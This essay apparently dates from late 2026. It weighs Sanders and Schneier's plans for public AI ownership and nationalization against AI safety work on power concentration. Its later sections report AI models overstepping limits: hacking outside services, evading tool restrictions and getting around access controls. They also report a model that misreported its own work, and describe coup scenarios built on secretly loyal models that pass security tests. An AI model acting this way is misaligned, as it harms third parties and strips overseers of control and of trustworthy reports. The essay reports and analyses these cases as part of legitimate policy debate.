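Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies. His bill, which he introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, and put the shares in a national investment fund, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. The president would nominate a seven-person commission to run the fund, and the Senate would confirm its members. The senator values the fund at about $7 trillion and expects a 5% annual dividend, which would come to $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not make a profit, so it is unclear when they could pay a dividend.

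Ten days earlier, Sanders and Schneier had argued against the idea, although they share the senator's aims. If the government owned half of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, its fund managers would want chip sales to grow, just as private investors do. The government would then have reasons to weaken regulation, suppress competition and push AI into places where it does not belong. Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, where a state fund owns shares in oil companies. Owning the shares does not seem to have made the companies greener, and it has made the government slower to act on climate change.

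Norway's fund holds only minority stakes, while the senator's plan would give the public half the votes and equal representation on each board. The public could then block a harmful decision more easily, but it would still have a financial reason to allow it, so the objection still applies.

Sanders and Schneier would handle revenue and control separately. To raise revenue, they favor a tax on data centers' energy use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, or on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Either would recover some of the industry's profits for the public and make companies pay for more of the damage they cause. But either would also bring the government more money as AI use grows, which creates a milder form of the conflict they see in the stock fund. An energy tax on data centers would also miss AI that runs on phones and laptops, which Schneier and Sanders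 expect may soon become more common.

To give the public some control over the technology, they want public AI. They distinguish this from "sovereign AI", a slogan they say technology companies use to sell computing to governments without giving the public any control. Private companies would have to match or beat the public models to win business, much as private insurers would have to compete with a public health plan.

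Sanders and Schneier's best example is still Apertus, whose Swiss developers trained it on appropriately licensed data, using an existing public supercomputer that runs on hydropower. They say it "blows" OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "out of the water" on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules.

A weaker model puts little competitive pressure on a stronger one if customers mainly want performance. Chinese companies already give away better models, as *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* points out, so a public model adds little pressure on price. Apertus is more useful as proof that a developer can respect copyright and document its work. A government could therefore refuse to buy AI products that fall below the same standard.

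### Nationalizing the companies

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over rather than let their staff and products disappear.

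They would split each company in two. Its research and product teams would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional bodies would own the computers and run them like water or electricity utilities, under strict rules on what they charge. The new agencies would give up pursuing artificial general intelligence and aim to make AI useful to the public. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

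Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing and in the AI industry, wrote *A critique of the call for public AI* in response to a 2024 report from Vanderbilt University, but his main objection also applies to that last condition. He says there is no such thing as "more affordable mission-driven staff" in AI, and that experts will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

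Schneier and Sanders anticipate this objection and reply that unhappy employees can go elsewhere, if any private lab can still afford them. Google and Meta probably could, since neither depends on selling AI models for its income. But Lockwood's own examples suggest that a public AI lab would not have to pay civil service salaries, because contractors run national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Schneier and Sanders would then have to drop the pay limit, which is one of the parts of their plan that is easier to sell to taxpayers.

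### How long would the companies' power last?

It seems odd to call these companies the greatest risk facing society in July and plan for their collapse in August. Schneier and Sanders suggest one way to reconcile the two when they write that the companies seem to be betting they can go public and enrich their investors and employees "before the bubble bursts". Those people would keep their money after a crash, and a federal law against state regulation would outlast the companies that had lobbied for it.

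The claim about whole industries is harder to defend. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million a year for work that AI could do for $100,000 in computing costs. A company with the only suitable model could charge $900,000 and keep most of the savings. If five companies sell equally good models, competition pushes the price toward $100,000, and the law firm or its clients keep the savings. Junior lawyers may still lose their jobs, and wealth may still become more concentrated, but the AI companies wouldn't capture that wealth unless they had a lasting technical lead or customers who couldn't easily switch.

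The leading AI companies may have an advantage over their competitors. Sanders and Schneier argue that the models are nearly equal, citing evidence that users prefer a company's best model to the second or even the tenth best only about six times in ten. These ratings show which answers people like, and many everyday questions don't need the strongest model. But a business that wants AI to do difficult legal or engineering work may pay a lot for a model that is a few months ahead. If so, the companies are more powerful than the August essay suggests, and less likely to need rescuing.

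### Who would control a national AI lab?

Nationalization is also hard to reconcile with Sanders and Schneier's 2025 warning that a leader could redirect an automated government by changing a model's instructions. Presidents appoint the heads of federal agencies, so an administration that blacklisted Anthropic for limiting the use of its models could tell a nationalized Anthropic to remove the limits, and nobody at the company could refuse the sale. Sanders and Schneier had recognized the problem in December 2025, when they told readers who did not trust the federal government to run AI in the public interest that "we don't either."

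Their essays suggest a reply. A public lab would have no shareholders, so it would not share the stock fund's interest in profit. But a president might want to favor supporters or punish opponents even without a profit motive. Congress would oversee the lab, but a statute it had passed did not stop DOGE from cutting the humanities grants.

Local control of the computers is a better safeguard. A state utility could keep running an older model or refuse to add a partisan instruction. But it would still depend on the federal lab for new models, and training determines much of how a model behaves. Schneier and Sanders say that public models could be open and transparent. If the law required the lab to publish every model and its standing instructions, outsiders could compare versions and states could keep one they trusted. That requirement would limit a president's control more than congressional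 oversight would, but a president could still decide what the lab trained next.

Their own December 2025 proposal carries less of this risk. They wanted the federal government to help states pay to develop public AI, because states are closer to the people and deliver most government services. Few states could afford to train a leading model, but many could adapt an open-weight one, and no president could change all the states' models at once.

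## How his view compares with AI safety concerns about power

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its researchers worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. Some also worry, as Sanders does, that AI will let a few people dominate everyone else. Sanders and Schneier have mostly treated the field as a distraction from that problem, and their criticism has grown sharper since 2023.

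### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023), Schneier and Sanders sort the people arguing about AI into three camps. "Doomsayers" fear that a superintelligent AI could kill or enslave humanity. Schneier and Sanders put AI safety researchers in this camp, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. "Reformers" work on present harms, such as racist policing and the low pay of Kenyan contractors who did traumatic work for OpenAI. "Warriors" talk about terrorists and an arms race with China, some out of real concern and some for money.

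Schneier and Sanders largely sided with the reformers. They wrote that people should not dismiss the "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" out of hand or let them distract from more immediate concerns. They cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks the dangers will come gradually enough to leave time to change course. They also cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says that fears about AI wiping out humanity are really fears about uncontrolled capitalism.

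By July 2026, Schneier and Sanders were using the doomsayers' vocabulary, calling the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite sides on regulation but profit from the same "mystique", the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important challenge. They described both companies' safety positions as "more marketing than principled concern". In August, they called the companies' goal of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence "fanciful and anti-social".

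### A coup without soldiers

The 2023 essay did not mention that safety researchers might study concentrated power themselves, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought did in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. The report argues that people trying to seize a country have always needed soldiers and officials, enough of whom may refuse to help. If AI can do their work, the plotters no longer have to persuade them, so a very small group could stage a coup even in an established democracy.

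Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, so that military robots running them pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until they were powerful enough to take over.

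Sanders and Schneier make the same argument about civil servants that is made here about armies. Fisher (2025) connects the two in *Liberty by Design*. He calls the human checks inside institutions "implicit guardrails": employees refuse illegal tasks or report them to the public, most soldiers would not fire on civilians, and an institution fails if enough people leave it. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to oversee an executive that also uses it, much as Sanders and Schneier want lawmakers to use AI to strengthen their own position.

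### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they cannot run without human work. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, and about 70% of GDP is consumer spending. If AI does the work, most of that money no longer goes to workers, who then have less to spend and less influence over what companies produce.

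Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to go back to human workers. Governments' incentives change too. If a state collects $80 of every $100 in tax from wages, a general strike would soon empty its treasury. If AI companies' profits supply the $80 instead, the same strike threatens only the remaining $20, and the state has less reason to listen to the strikers.

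Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice their loss of influence in time, because the economy could grow quickly and most people could become richer. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford basic necessities. Efforts to stop the process in one area would meet pressure from the others, since companies that profit from automation would spend some of their profits on changing policy and public opinion. This is a good answer to Brooks, because a danger that arrives slowly can still be hard to reverse if the people who want to reverse it lose money and political influence along the way.

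*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a weak point in the theory, the assumption that AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Unemployed workers can still vote, and voters showed that they can obstruct the industry when they rejected almost every data center on the November 2026 ballot. An economy that impoverished its customers might also struggle to pay for better AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI companies could sell to one another, but that would require a far more automated economy than today's.

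### Where the accounts differ

In all three accounts, rulers and companies need human cooperation, which checks their power, and automation can remove that check. The accounts differ on most other points.

| | Sanders and Schneier | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI required | Today's models, or slightly better ones | AI more broadly capable than people | AI that outcompetes people at almost all work |
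| Timescale | Already happening | A sudden seizure, once such AI exists | Gradual, with no decisive moment |
| Who gains | Technology companies' owners and government executives | A small group or one person | Possibly no human at all |
| Remedies | Regulation, taxes, campaign finance reform and public AI | Rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest AI | Measuring and protecting human influence, with no complete plan |

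Part of the disagreement is easy to miss because AI safety researchers reserve the word "existential" for harm that humanity could never undo. A dictatorship that no longer needed human soldiers or workers might qualify. Sanders and Schneier describe serious harms, such as corporate lobbying and inequality, but propose to reverse them with taxes and election law. Their claim would be stronger if they connected it to their own argument about civil servants, because a government that has automated its staff could be much harder to remove.

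Sanders and Schneier's remedies would still help with some of the risks that safety researchers fear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many actors, so there is no single plotter to stop. Addressing it would largely mean managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Public services and taxes on AI are well suited to this. Detecting a hidden loyalty in a military model would require technical audits. Sanders and Schneier's transparency proposals would make those audits easier but would not replace them.

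Sanders and Schneier value open-weight models because they let states, universities and small firms use AI without depending on a few suppliers. Many safety researchers worry that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it afterward. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which the strongest systems are shared with several institutions that can watch one another. This would spread power less widely than open weights but keep some control over misuse.

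### Is the companies' concern about safety marketing?

Sanders and Schneier directed their accusation about marketing at companies, but many of the people who warn about AI don't work for one. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists no AI company among its six authors' affiliations. Governments have also found problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

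OpenAI has made some expensive decisions too. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

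During that second pause, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

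Ordinary self-interest explains the decision better than a wish to add to the mystique. A company can advertise a product by calling it too powerful to sell, but OpenAI said that this model misled its users, which is a poor advertisement. Business customers don't want software that misreports its own work, and a company whose models hack other firms can expect lawsuits. The cost was also limited, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

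So the decisions are good evidence that the safety problems are real, though they show little about how principled OpenAI is. Sanders and Schneier's charge treats these as one question, but a danger may be real even if a company talks about it for commercial reasons.

### Who benefits from safety rules?

Sanders and Schneier's argument is stronger on the effects of regulation. In 2023 they warned that the rules OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. For example, a $20 million safety review would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion training run, but 20% to the cost of a $100 million run.

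OpenAI has since asked for rules of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A month later, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for "collective action among frontier labs", backed by governments, to keep safety in step with capabilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has also proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each new threshold that their safeguards work, though OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold.

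These rules need not hurt small companies, because most don't train frontier models. But they would restrict a challenger once it became good enough to threaten the leaders. Companies that agree to slow down together also compete less. In its policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to impose security requirements on services that host AI models, which would apply to more than frontier developers. A state that ran an open-weight model as public AI might have to meet those requirements too.

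But a sincere company might propose the same rules. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, which is true of any costly precaution. Companies also do not always want strict regulation. Schneier and Sanders noted that US technology giants asked Europe to exempt their general-purpose models from its toughest requirements. The details of the rules matter more than the company's motive. If an independent agency set the threshold and public money helped smaller developers pay for the reviews, the rules would protect incumbents much less than if the leading labs agreed on a threshold among themselves. Sanders and Schneier need a similar arrangement, because the state regulation and transparency they favor would also cost small companies proportionally more.

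### Is general intelligence fanciful?

The August 2026 essay gives no technical reason for calling artificial general intelligence fanciful, and the pace of progress makes the word hard to defend. According to Fisher, in early 2023 AI could write only small pieces of code that take a person a few seconds. By May 2025 it could routinely finish programming tasks that take a person half an hour. Zeff reported that OpenAI expects its future models to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, which it canceled.

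Fisher also wrote that many AI companies expected to have AI that writes better versions of itself within two or three years. That forecast could prove wrong, and the companies have a commercial interest in raising expectations. But instead of dismissing it, Sanders and Schneier could make the better argument that people and organizations may adapt slowly, which would limit AI's effects even if its capabilities keep improving quickly.

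Sanders and Schneier's concerns about power don't depend on general intelligence being impossible. In July they warned that AI companies want to replace teachers, doctors and lawyers. A company that could do all of that would be close to general intelligence, a goal they called fanciful a month later. If AI becomes more capable, a leader will need fewer officials and a company can take over more of the economy. Their concerns would then be more urgent, and today's models would be a poor guide to how much time is left to address them.

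### Obedience

All these arguments depend on whether AI does what its controller wants. The leader Sanders and Schneier describe can redirect an agency with one change to a prompt only if the model follows the new prompt. A coup with robot soldiers likewise requires the robots to obey. If models do not follow instructions, power is harder to concentrate, but people face a loss of control over AI instead.

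Current models mostly follow instructions, with some worrying exceptions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of misbehavior by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

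The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier. In a September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic wrote that its models pursued no goal beyond their assigned exercises and never hid what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it.

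In the hacking incidents, the models broke limits to finish their assignments, whereas a conscientious civil servant would refuse an assignment that required breaking a limit. The models' kind of disobedience would do nothing to restrain a bad leader. A model told to reduce a benefits agency's spending might even obstruct appeals in ways the agency's director had never thought of.

Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power. At present, the company that trains a model largely decides what counts as unlawful, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about more than one contract. A refusal that protects citizens from a president also gives a private company a veto over an elected government. Sanders and Schneier would have legislatures write the limits, which would work well with the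 Forethought researchers' proposal that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's choices decide the matter.

A would-be dictator should also worry about whether AI will obey him. If he used it to replace the soldiers and officials who might have resisted him, he would lose the people who could watch the AI for him. He could then lose the country to the AI if its training had gone wrong or someone else had given it a hidden loyalty. An attempted coup could therefore make loss of control more likely, which gives people who fear rogue AI a reason to support Sanders's limits on concentrated power.

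Kulveit and colleagues also think perfectly obedient AI would not be enough. Even if each company's AI did exactly what its owner asked, the owners could still compete by removing people from one job after another.
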